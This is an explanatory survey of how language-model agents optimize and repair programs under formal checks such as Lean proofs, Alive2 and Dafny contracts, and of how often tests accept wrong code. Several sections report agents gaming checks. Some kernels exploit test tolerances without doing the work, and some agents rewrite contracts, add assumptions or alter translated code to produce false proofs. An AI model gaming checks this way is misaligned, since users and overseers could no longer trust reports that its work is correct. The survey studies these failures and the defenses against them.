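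The agent can't tell from a failed proof whether the new function is wrong or the proof is just incomplete, so it has to decide whether to keep trying or switch to a function that is easier to prove. In another case, the agent kept every step of the old algorithm but stored the numbers in an array instead of a list. The proof only had to relate each array to the list it represented, and the function still ran 125 times faster.

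### Shortcuts that work only for some inputs

A fast function *g* may give the right answer only when the input meets some condition *P*. It can still be part of an equivalent replacement if the program tests the condition first:

*h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) if *P*(*x*) holds, and *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) otherwise.

The agent has to prove that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) whenever *P*(*x*) holds. For any such *x*, *h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), and for every other *x*, *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) by definition. So *h* equals *f* on all inputs, even if *g* returns wrong results when *P*(*x*) doesn't hold.

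This guarded replacement has to test *P* on every call. Suppose *P* holds for a fraction *q* of calls, and that *f*, *g* and the test take average times *t_f*, *t_g* and *t_P* whatever the input. The replacement is faster on average when

*t_P* < *q*(*t_f* − *t_g*).

For example, the smallest number in a sorted list is the first one. But testing whether a list is sorted takes about as long as searching it for the smallest number, so a guard would save no time. If the calling code already guarantees a sorted list, it can use *g* directly. Guards with fast tests are more promising. In one application, an agent changed a function that computes powers of ten so that it returned immediately when the exponent was zero. The new version ran 9.29 times faster on a benchmark that included zero exponents.

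Proofs also make it safe to show an agent the workload. An agent checked only by tests can store the answers to the test inputs it knows and get everything else wrong. If it has to prove that the new program matches the original on every input, it can use the workload only to choose which inputs to speed up. Ye and colleagues withheld the workload anyway because they wanted to measure general improvements.

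### Why faster functions barely speed up an application

The study covered individual functions and whole applications. The functions were the 189 reference implementations in Verina, a benchmark of small Lean programs written to be correct rather than fast. For 156 of them, agents found a faster version with a proof that it does the same as the original. The largest speed-up, 128,292 times, came from replacing a long sum with a formula.

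Most gains were much smaller. The median speed-up was 1.117 times, counting functions without an improvement as 1, and only 38 functions became more than twice as fast. Differences this small are hard to measure. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which identical programs appeared to differ in speed by a factor of 1.12 on average. They reduced this noise by running each pair nine times in alternating order, but a few of the smallest improvements could still be measurement error.

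Few complete applications exist in Lean, so they also built AQUEDUCT, a system of agents that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. In 17 translated applications, agents chose functions to optimize and produced 92 proved replacements, all of them faster. Some removed obvious waste. One function eliminated duplicates from a list by rebuilding the list after every insertion, and its replacement did the same in a single pass.

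The 92 functions sped up by an average of 1.864 times, using the geometric mean, which is the usual average for ratios. The applications sped up by an average of only 1.120 times, and 4 of the 51 application runs tested did not improve at all. The reason is that an application also spends time in code that nobody has rewritten. If the rewritten functions account for a share *p* of the running time and become *s* times faster, the whole application becomes

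1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. With *s* = 1.864, an overall gain of 1.120 corresponds to *p* of about 23%. This is only a rough illustration, since both numbers vary between applications. But even if those functions took no time at all, the application would be only 1.3 times faster.

The study excluded reading and writing data, so those operations got no faster. The agents chose what to optimize by reading the code. Ye and colleagues suggest testing whether agents do better when they first measure where an application spends its time.

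### The proof stops at the Lean version

The 92 proofs compare new Lean functions with old Lean functions. No proof connects the Lean applications to the C, C++, Go or Rust programs they came from. AQUEDUCT only tested that connection:

original program → (tested) → Lean translation → (proved) → faster Lean program

Three agents translated each program using different strategies, and other agents wrote tests, looking especially for inputs on which the translations disagreed. A control program chose the translation that best matched the original, and repair agents worked on the remaining differences. Across 40 programs, the final translations passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, compared with 68.17% for translations by a single agent. The translation of the archiving program 7zip passed only 62.74%. The proof shows that the faster version does the same as the translation,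 so if the translation ignores a rare option that the original supported, the faster version does too.

The translations were also slow. Even after optimization, the applications ran at about 15% of the originals' speed on average, and only 3 of the 51 runs were faster than the original. The study shows that agents can prove substantial changes to realistic code, but the resulting applications are not yet practical replacements.

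Ye and colleagues propose a way around both problems for some Rust programs. An existing tool, Aeneas, translates code written in a subset of Rust into Lean functions. An agent could rewrite the Rust code directly and prove that the Lean translations of the old and new versions are equal. The program would still run as fast native code, but its users would have to trust that Aeneas translated both versions correctly.

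### Automatic checks inside a compiler

LLVM lets developers check changes without translating applications into Lean or writing a proof. It converts programs from many languages into one intermediate language and optimizes them there. Alive2, a validator by Lopes and colleagues, translates the versions of a function in this language before and after a change into logical formulas. A solver then searches for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not.

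Alive2 checks refinement, which is slightly weaker than equality. Some operations, such as dividing by zero, have no defined result in LLVM. If the old function would perform such an operation on some input, the new one may do anything on that input. On all other inputs, it has to behave as the old one could have. The check has found many errors, including 47 previously unreported bugs when Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's own tests.

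Alive2's main weakness is loops. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignores any input that would need more repetitions. If the limit is eight, Alive2 misses an error that first appears on the ninth repetition. Some optimizations combine 32 repetitions of the old loop into one of the new, so covering two repetitions of the new loop takes 64 copies of the old loop's body. More copies make the problem harder to solve, and as Lopes and colleagues raised the limit, Alive2 ran out of time or memory more often and confirmed fewer optimizations. *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation* (Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte, 2026) proposes giving each loop its own limit instead of one for the whole program.

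Even with a limit, Alive2 often gives no answer. Lopes and colleagues tried it on LLVM's optimizations of five real programs, which gave about 24,000 pairs of functions to compare. It confirmed 22% of them and found 84 violations. For nearly all the other pairs, Alive2 ran out of time or memory or didn't support a feature they used.

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, used Alive2 to check a language model's work. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 loops so that the processor would handle eight numbers at a time instead of one. Each result went through random tests and then, if it passed, through Alive2:

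| Outcome | Loops |
|---|---|
| Failed the random tests | 24 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 proved it wrong | 37 |
| Passed the tests, and Alive2 verified it | 57 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 could not decide | 31 |

At least 37 of the 125 loops that passed the tests (about 30%) were therefore wrong. In one of them, the original read from an array only when a condition held, but the new version read eight elements of that array every time, which could cause undefined behaviour that the original avoided. The random tests didn't reveal this error.

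Models newer than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would not remove Alive2's own limits, which caused many of the undecided cases. Taneja and colleagues verified the 57 loops by assuming that arrays never overlap in memory and that the number of repetitions fits the new loop exactly. They also checked only one repetition of each new loop. When Alive2 can't decide, a system can keep the original loop.

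### Lean proofs for LLVM

A proof by induction can cover every repetition of a loop. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a system that uses a language model to write such proofs. An ordinary program first states the refinement theorem and proves the routine parts. The model fills in the rest, and Lean's kernel checks the result. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean also checks, and whichever succeeds first settles whether the theorem holds.

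One of their examples replaces a loop with a single division. The old function divides *n* by *a*, rounds down to get *x*, then repeatedly subtracts *b* from *x* and counts the subtractions in *q* until *x* is less than *b*. The new function divides *n* by *ab* and rounds down. The proof uses the invariant

*q* + ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ = ⌊*n*/(*ab*)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *n* = 100, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the loop starts at *x* = 33 and *q* = 0, and the left side is 0 + 8. After one subtraction, it is 1 + 7. In general, each subtraction adds 1 to *q* and takes 1 from ⌊*x*/*b*⌋, so their sum stays the same. When *x* falls below *b*, ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ is zero, and *q* is the answer that the new function gives. The argument works for any number of subtractions. The full proof also has to show that no number exceeds the size the computer can store.

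Trivet proved all 74 valid changes in its test set correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Half of the cases left the number of bits in each integer open, so a single proof covered every allowed size. Alive2 can check only one size at a time. On 30 valid changes with fixed sizes and no loops, Alive2 verified 20 and Trivet verified all 30. Liao and colleagues chose half of these changes because Alive2 couldn't finish checking them in ten seconds, so the comparison understates how well Alive2 does on ordinary cases. On the other half, Alive2 took under a second per change, while Trivet took about eight minutes on average.

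In the one invalid case that Trivet left unresolved, a loop that adds *x* to a total *n* times became the multiplication *x* × *n*. The two agree for all ordinary numbers. But if *n* is zero and *x* is an ill-defined value, which LLVM allows, the loop returns 0 because it never uses *x*, while the multiplication returns an ill-defined result. The model failed to find this counterexample in five attempts, but the kernel accepted no false proof from it.

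Trivet handles a much narrower range of programs than Ye and colleagues' agents. It covers only integer operations, and the only loops it currently supports are simple ones that the new version of the program removes. Proofs for changes without loops cost about $1.50 each. That might be reasonable for a rule that will become part of LLVM and run millions of times, but it would be expensive for every function in a large program.

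### A correct optimizer that made programs slower

A system can satisfy its checker and still optimize poorly. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) studies lazification, which delays computing a function's argument until the function needs it. This saves time if the function often ignores the argument, but otherwise the extra bookkeeping slows the program down. An existing tool, Wyvern, uses hand-written rules to decide when lazification is worthwhile.

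Singh and colleagues trained a language model on Wyvern's decisions, then had Alive2 check the model's rewrites of programs it hadn't seen. When a rewrite failed, the model received the error report and tried again. Nineteen programs failed at first, mostly because of syntax errors, and all passed within nine rounds. Singh and colleagues observed no violations in the accepted programs. Alive2's limit on loops still applies, so acceptance doesn't prove that a program is correct on all inputs.

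The programs optimized by the model took almost twice as long to run on average as those optimized by Wyvern. The median time was also about 75% higher, so a few extreme cases don't explain the whole difference. Only 9.8% of the model's programs ran at least as fast as Wyvern's. In about three-quarters of the programs, the model lazified fewer functions than Wyvern and the result was slower.

Timing both versions and keeping the faster one, as the editing loop does with plans, would have prevented the loss.

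### How often tests accept wrong programs

Most learned optimizers still rely on tests. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026), for example, has an agent write extra tests for the optimized program. It acknowledges that these tests can miss errors and leaves translation validation for future work.

The best measurements of what tests miss come from GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that KernelBench, a popular benchmark, tries five random inputs of one fixed size, so a kernel can pass and still fail on other sizes. When the study varied the inputs more widely, its tests caught all 9 faulty kernels in a set of 24 and passed the 15 correct ones.

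Tolerances are another weakness. Tests of decimal arithmetic have to allow small errors, but if every correct answer is smaller than the allowed error, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two accepted kernels that exploited the tolerance and didn't do the required work. Nobody had trained the model to exploit the test, and training that rewards passing such tests could make the problem worse.

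In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), Ye and colleagues audited kernels that an optimization system had accepted and found correctness failures in 39.5% of them. They attribute the gap between acceptance and correctness mainly to what the usual tests leave out, so stricter tolerances alone would not close it. They recommend also testing inputs of different sizes, infinite and undefined numbers, and whether repeated runs give the same answer.

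Some falsely accepted programs give the right answers but break another rule of the task. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined kernels accepted by six existing test systems. Among those on which its audit could reach a verdict, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed, depending on the system. Most of these had broken a rule against handing the main calculation to an existing library. In the two main collections, only 4% to 10% of the accepted kernels showed evidence of wrong output. Human reviewers, who applied a somewhat more lenient rule about libraries, put the overall failure rate in those collections at 44% to 52%, compared with the audit's 56% to 71%. A proof that a kernel gives the same answers as the original program wouldn't catch a forbidden library call.

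Some systems use a language model to judge the result instead. In *More with Less* (2026), which translates scientific programs for parallel computers, a language model reviewed 999 translations after a basic check of their output. It rejected 117 that the basic check had accepted. Some contained placeholders instead of the real calculation, and others skipped the step meant to verify their results. The review probably caught many real errors, but a language model can also misjudge a translation. T-LLM combines a language-model judge with a bounded checker for C programs, and Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for it.

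## Repairing a program while its specification stays fixed

A program that needs repair gives wrong answers, so it can't serve as the specification for the new version, as a correct program can during optimization. Someone has to describe the correct behaviour separately, and that description must stay fixed while a learned model changes the code.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the description takes the form of a contract. The precondition, marked `requires`, is what a caller must ensure before running the code. The postcondition, marked `ensures`, is what the code must then deliver. The program below should add the whole numbers from 0 to *n*. It is adapted from an example by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, with a bug added:

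```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    total := total + k;   // bug: these two lines
    k := k + 1;           // are in the wrong order
  }
}
```

Dafny checks that the loop invariants hold before the loop starts, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends. Here the second check fails. If the total is *k*(*k* + 1)/2 before a pass, the invariant requires it to grow by *k* + 1, but the loop adds only *k*. For *n* = 1, the program returns 0 instead of 1.

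A model could respond in several ways:

| Patch | Result in Dafny | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two lines | verifies | yes |
| Change the second invariant to total = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 | loop passes, postcondition fails | not yet, the bug remains |
| Make that change and add *n* to the total after the loop | verifies | yes |
| Change the postcondition to total = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | verifies once the invariant matches | no, the bug is now the specification |
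| Add the precondition *n* = 0 | verifies | no, it excludes every input that gives a wrong answer |
| Assume the postcondition at the end, and delete the failing invariant | verifies | no, Dafny accepts an assumption without proof |

The model can safely edit the code and the invariants, because a wrong invariant makes one of the checks fail. It must not edit the contract or add assumptions.

A fixed contract also limits how much Dafny has to recheck. When another method calls `SumTo`, Dafny verifies the call using only the contract, so a patch to the code inside `SumTo` leaves the caller's proof valid. Only the proof for `SumTo` itself has to be redone. A change to the postcondition could invalidate the proof of every caller.

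### From a failed check to a patch

Here too, a failed check may only mean that the proof is incomplete. If someone deletes the second invariant from the correct version of `SumTo`, Dafny can no longer prove the postcondition, although the code still works. A counterexample such as *n* = 1 shows that a faulty program really is wrong, because anyone can run the program on that input and see the wrong answer.

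Breen and colleagues' system, also called AxDafny, makes up to 20 attempts at each task:

1. A language model writes the whole file, including the code and its invariants.
2. An ordinary program checks that the original contract clauses are still there and searches for forbidden constructs such as `assume`.
3. Dafny tries to verify the file. If it fails, it reports which checks failed and where, sometimes with a counterexample.
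4. A second language model looks for tricks that the fixed checks miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

The next attempt receives the previous file, the feedback and a running summary of what earlier attempts learned.

On DafnyBench, where the code is correct and the model has to restore missing invariants and assertions, the system verified 92.7% of 782 programs. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, verified 68.5% in a single attempt. The system did worse when it had to write both code and proof for competition problems, verifying 56.4% of 250 problems overall and 28% of the hardest group. A single attempt by GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% overall. Neither benchmark starts from a bug that someone else wrote, so the results mainly show how well models repair their own failed attempts.

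Breen and colleagues also ran the verified solutions to the easy and medium problems on the competition's original tests. Of 127 solutions, 38 passed, 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The contracts did not limit running time, so the model could use slow algorithms that were easy to verify. A slow verified program could still serve as the reference implementation for a faster one.

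When several checks fail at once, the order of repairs can matter. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. In one example, a program sums the numbers up to *n* and stores the total in 64 bits. Verus reported that the invariant might fail and that the total might overflow. An existing repair system tackled the overflow first and made no progress in five rounds. Starting with the invariant led to a complete proof in five rounds, because a bound on the true sum also helps to rule out overflow.

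Jiang and colleagues trained a network to choose which type of error to repair next. They tested it on recordings of 1,270 repair tasks in which the system had tried different orders. The network raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194 (14.6% to 15.3%). Always choosing the best recorded order would have verified only 200, because no recorded order led to a proof in the other 1,070 tasks. Most of those failures need better patches.

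### Keeping the frozen part frozen

A model can easily change the contract despite an instruction not to, so a program has to compare the contract's text with the original. A test that only looks for the original clauses would accept the extra precondition *n* = 0, because every original clause is still present. AxDafny's later review might catch this, and the scoring rules for both benchmarks forbid any change to the given contract.

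Contracts also depend on definitions outside them. If a postcondition requires that a list `IsSorted`, a model can leave the postcondition alone and redefine `IsSorted` to be true of every list. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, prevent this with a contract lock that covers every definition the contract uses, including those in libraries. A person approves the contract first, and any later change needs explicit confirmation. The model also can't change the algorithm and may add only ghost code, which helps the proof and is removed at compilation. With these rules, they verified 37 algorithms, including a notoriously difficult test of how well connected a graph is.

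The repair prompt in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) instead keeps the algorithm fixed and lets the model change preconditions, postconditions and invariants. This can produce a specification for code that people already trust, but with the faulty `SumTo`, the model could write a postcondition that matches the bug. The prompt is designed for programs that include test assertions, which offer some protection because Dafny could not prove that `SumTo(3)` equals 6 from the wrong postcondition.

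Most software is written in languages without a verifier like Dafny's, which adds a translation that can also go wrong. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, has an agent translate small Python programs into Dafny and try to prove a stated property. The agent never patches the Python. It repairs only the proof, and the system freezes everything else in stages:

- From the documentation, the agent defines the library functions that the program uses and writes the precondition. Both are frozen before it sees the property.
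- It then translates the program. Every line carries a provenance tag, which either quotes the Python line it came from or marks it as new. The system rejects untagged lines, where rewritten logic could hide. The agent receives only syntax and type errors at this stage, so it can't adjust the translation to suit the proof.
- The system adds the property and freezes it. The agent may now write invariants, lemmas and assertions. In every round, a program checks that the frozen parts are unchanged.

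One example program adds 1 to every number in a list and takes the average. The property to prove is that the result equals the original average plus 1. To prove it, the agent added a lemma that the sum grows by the length of the list. A faulty version of the program adds 1 to the sum only once, so for the list 0, 0 it returns 1/2 instead of 1. An agent that could edit the translated code could correct the mistake there and produce a valid proof about the corrected translation, while the original program remained faulty.

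Lahiri measured how often agents produce false proofs, using 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones. An agent with no stages or frozen parts "proved" 98% of both groups. It had rewritten the code in 57% of its false proofs, restated the property with invented library functions in 35%, and added an explicit assumption in 8%. With the stages in place, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 72 of the correct programs and only 5 of the buggy ones.

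The checks kept the frozen text from changing, but whether that text was correct still depended on the model. In three of the five remaining proofs, the agent had described the inputs too narrowly, for example by allowing only whole numbers where Python also accepted fractions. In a fourth, it had defined Python's `max` function by copying the buggy program's loop, which added 1 to the answer, and the error was frozen along with the rest of the library. In the fifth, the benchmark was at fault, because the program failed only on inputs that its documentation excluded. The weaker GPT-5 mini proved 38 of the buggy programs under the same checks.

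### Fixing a specification in the middle of a proof

Larger proofs often contain specifications that nobody needs to freeze permanently. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, verified a processor design that can start an instruction before earlier ones have finished. They proved that any number of its cores, connected to an idealized memory, behave only in ways that a formal version of the RISC-V instruction set allows. For a single core, the proof has two steps:

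hardware design ⊑ out-of-order specification ⊑ in-order specification

The symbol ⊑ stands for "refines". Another proof connects many in-order cores to the instruction set.

Language-model agents wrote most of the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant. They could change invariants and helper lemmas freely, but needed approval to change the hardware design or any specification. An agent then found a mistake in the out-of-order specification. For simplicity, Lee and Kang had left out the state of a load (a read from memory) that is waiting to send its request. Without that state, the specification allowed behaviour that the in-order specification forbids. The agent gave examples and correctly proposed restoring the state.

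This mistake could not have produced a false theorem about the processor. If *A* ⊑ *B* and *B* ⊑ *C*, then *A* ⊑ *C*, and the middle specification *B* doesn't appear in that conclusion. A wrong *B* can make one of the steps impossible to prove, but once both are proved, the conclusion holds even if *B* is wrong. Requiring approval for changes to *B* therefore protects the plan of the proof more than its conclusion.

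Mistakes at the two ends of the chain matter more because both ends appear in the theorem. When an agent added instructions that read and write memory in one indivisible step, its first version of the instruction-set specification was too strict. It always placed the write after the core's earlier writes, but the hardware can make it visible before them. Lee and Kang had to suggest the right rule. After another extension of that specification, they compared about 500 lines of generated definitions with the original by hand.

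### When no permitted patch is correct

Freezing too much can make a repair impossible. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves this for programs built from logic gates. The smallest has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate combines *v*₁ and *v*₂, another combines *v*₃ and *v*₄, and a top gate combines their results. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1), and all three start as AND. The repaired program should compute

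(*v*₁ AND *v*₂) OR (*v*₃ AND *v*₄).

Changing the top gate to OR is enough to repair the program. Suppose instead that the top gate is frozen as AND and a model may edit only the lower two. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the correct answer is 1. The right-hand gate receives 0 and 0, so it returns 0 whether it is AND, OR or XOR. The top gate then returns 0 regardless of the left-hand gate. No permitted patch is correct, so a better model or more attempts can't help. The same argument works for larger programs of this kind.

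Lu used these programs to separate the effect of permissions from the effect of search. One search method submits candidates to the verifier in a fixed order. The other is counterexample-guided: whenever a candidate fails, it stores the input that exposed the error and skips later candidates that give the wrong answer on it. The skipping never loses a correct candidate, which by definition gives the right answer on every input. No language model took part. The table shows the average number of verifier calls needed to find a correct program when one existed:

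| Inputs | Editable gates | Functions within reach | Calls, fixed order | Calls, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | lower 2 | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | all 3 | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | lowest 4 | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | all 7 | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

Counterexamples greatly reduced the work of searching but did not increase the number of functions the search could repair. Only wider permissions increased that number, and they also added candidates to the search. The reduction in computing time is smaller than it appears from the table, because the guided method still has to test skipped candidates on its stored inputs.

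A counterexample can also show that the permissions are too narrow. The input 1, 1, 0, 0 rules out all nine programs with AND at the top, as well as six others whose left-hand gate is XOR. That leaves 12 of the 27 candidates if the top gate is editable, but none if it is frozen as AND, in which case the system can report that the task is impossible. Ordinary code has far too many possible patches to rule out this way, so after 20 failed attempts a system usually can't tell a difficult repair from an impossible one.

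A specification that demands too much has the same effect. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study programs that need repair after an update to Python, Node.js or the database SQLite. They build repairs from a limited set of code fragments, so they can run every combination. In an earlier experiment, four tasks had no correct repair when the output had to match the old program's exactly. When they kept only the users' requirements, each task had two to five correct repairs. Dropping the exact-match requirement changes the specification, so a person should make that decision, not the repair model.

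### Patches that only pass the tests

Most program repair relies on tests rather than a contract. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and overfitted if it passes them but is wrong. According to *ComPass* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that most plausible patches from the repair tools of the time were overfitted.

*PathFix* (He, Wang and Sun, 2025) gives an example with binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between a left end *L* and a right end *R*. The loop should continue while *L* ≤ *R*, but in the faulty program it continues while *L* ≤ *m*, where *m* is the middle position. For the list 1, 2, 3, the program fails to find 3 and never stops when it looks for 0. Given these two cases as tests, a repair tool called Angelix changed the condition to 0 < *m*. Both tests then pass, but a search for 4, which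 the faulty program handled correctly, now runs forever.

The method of He and colleagues compares the faulty program with a correct one that does the same job more simply, such as by checking every element in turn. This shows which groups of inputs fail. The method then works out which path through the program would give each failing group the right answer, and searches for a patch that sends the group down that path. Finally, it tests the groups that already worked, to catch patches like 0 < *m*.

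They tried it on QuixBugs, a set of 40 short faulty programs:

| Method | Fixed | Overfitted | No working patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemGraft, which checks only the failing paths | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| Language model alone | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| PathFix without a language model | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| PathFix with a language model | 37 | 0 | 3 |

The zeros are encouraging but are not a guarantee, because PathFix checks the previously working paths only with test cases. Its binary-search example also considers only three-element lists. The paper gives the condition that passed as *L* = *R*. If this is meant literally, the patch is overfitted as well. It works for every search of a three-element list, but in a four-element list the search stops before it reaches the last element.

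Overfitting is more common when the test is weak. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 GPT-4o patches that stopped a crash in the Linux kernel. Fourteen (45%) were wrong, and another seven changed the right functions without properly fixing the cause. The figure reported for CrashFixer, an earlier system, was 52% wrong.

A single well-chosen test can catch many wrong repairs. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, checks on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs the menu allowed. Adding one unusual input, based on the update's release notes, cut this to 6.5%. The result depends on which wrong repairs the menu allows. When they added some that matched the old output on typical inputs, about 17% of the added repairs still passed with the extra input.

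They also let models write whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without an error, these shares passed:

| Model | Typical inputs | With one unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are less certain, but its mistakes were much harder to catch. If this holds for other strong models, a falling error rate could hide a drop in the share of errors that tests catch.

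*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) emphasizes that more tests can expose more wrong patches but can never prove that a patch is right. Recorded test results can also list correct patches as failing. Language models sometimes reproduce the developer's own fix exactly, and such a copy ought to pass. Nafis checked these copies in an archive of repairs to Java programs. On bugs where both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had produced copies, the archive listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. The fixes were correct, so the fault lay in the software that ran the tests.

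## Completing and shortening machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians and verification engineers write machine-checked proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq). A theorem's statement plays the same role as a contract in Dafny, so the statement and every definition it uses must stay fixed. A model can replace the proof with any other valid one, because later theorems rely only on the statement. Nobody has to show that the new proof is equivalent to the old one, as they would for a rewritten program.

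### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. Take the statement "if P and Q, then Q and P". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of the whole statement is then a function that takes such a pair and swaps its parts:

```
fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The kernel computes the type of this term piece by piece. Since `h` proves "P and Q", its second part proves Q and its first part proves P. The new pair therefore proves "Q and P", as required. If the function returned the parts in their original order, the kernel would reject the term because it would contain a proof of P where a proof of Q is needed.

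Terms for longer theorems are too long to write by hand, so people write tactics instead. A tactic is a command, such as "use induction" or "simplify", that builds part of the term. After each tactic, Lean shows the remaining goals and the assumptions available for proving them. A tactic can search, guess or contain bugs without making an invalid proof pass, because the kernel checks the finished term regardless of how it was produced. For the same reason, a language model that writes tactics is not part of the trusted base.

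Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal without a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom, so a user can find gaps by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. It also warns that Lean can check that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is what its author intended.

### Filling the gaps in an outline

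Long proofs are easier to find in pieces. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential method from *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2023), in which a language model sketches a high-level outline and symbolic reasoning tools fill in the rest. Newer systems often use language models for both steps.

Here is an outline in Lean. The function `sumTo` adds the whole numbers from 0 to *n*, like the Dafny method in the previous section, and the theorem gives a formula for twice the sum:

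```
def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | k + 1 => sumTo k + (k + 1)

theorem sumTo_formula (n : Nat) : 2 * sumTo n = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => sorry
  | succ k ih =>
    have step : 2 * sumTo (k + 1) = 2 * sumTo k + 2 * (k + 1) := sorry
    have factor : k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) = (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1) := sorry
    rw [step, ih, factor]
```

The name `ih` stands for the induction hypothesis, the assumption that the formula holds for *k*. The last line derives the formula for *k* + 1 by rewriting the goal with `step`, `ih` and `factor` in turn. Lean checks this line before the gaps are filled, which shows whether filling them would complete the proof. Different provers can then work on the three gaps at the same time.

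An outline can pass this check even if its intermediate statements are false. Suppose the model writes `(k + 1)` instead of `2 * (k + 1)` in both `step` and `factor`. The last line still works, but for *k* = 0 the two statements reduce to 2 = 1 and 1 = 2. No prover can fill these gaps, so it is worth testing the statements on small numbers before trying to prove them.

With the correct outline, a model can fill the gaps like this:

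```
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    have step : 2 * sumTo (k + 1) = 2 * sumTo k + 2 * (k + 1) := by
      rw [sumTo]; ring
    have factor : k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) = (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1) := by
      ring
    rw [step, ih, factor]
```

Here `rfl` confirms that both sides compute to the same value, and `ring`, from Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, does routine algebra.

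In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used outlines to produce training data. One model turned written solutions into Lean outlines, usually with 2 to 10 steps, and a program turned each step into a separate theorem. They removed the trivial theorems, leaving 307,000, and a specialized prover proved 145,000 of these (47%). The rest probably include false statements as well as true ones that are hard to prove.

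### Shortening a proof that already checks

The finished proof of the formula names two intermediate facts, but Lean doesn't need them:

```
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [sumTo, Nat.mul_add, ih]; ring
```

The rewrites apply the definition of `sumTo`, multiply out the bracket and substitute the induction hypothesis. Then `ring` finishes the algebra.

Proofs from provers trained by reinforcement learning contain much more that can be removed, because the training rewards only correctness, regardless of length. Gu and colleagues mention a proof of one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

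ImProver, a system by Ahuja and colleagues, works mainly on proofs written by people. It gives GPT-4o the goals that remain after each tactic, along with relevant examples and error messages. ImProver reduced the number of tactics by an average of 21%, compared with 3.7% for GPT-4o alone. It improved only 35% of the proofs and left the rest unchanged.

Gu and colleagues instead trained a small model, ProofOptimizer, to shorten proofs by other models. It writes many shorter versions, keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts and starts again from there:

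| Source of the problems | Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average cut per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competitions | 194 | 334 tokens | 75 tokens | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench, a university competition | 75 | 1,468 tokens | 811 tokens | 57.2% |
| 2025 IMO | 4 | 22,665 tokens | 11,737 tokens | about 50% |

Most of the shorter proofs also checked faster. On miniF2F, 114 of the 194 proofs checked more than 10% faster. But some took much longer to check, usually because a short brute-force tactic had replaced a longer but more efficient argument.

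*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with its own system, which gives a language model relevant strategies from a collection of about 9,000. When the system aimed only for short proofs, it shortened the miniF2F proofs by 88% and reduced checking time by an average of 1.46 seconds per proof, but the average percentage change in checking time was an increase of 104%.

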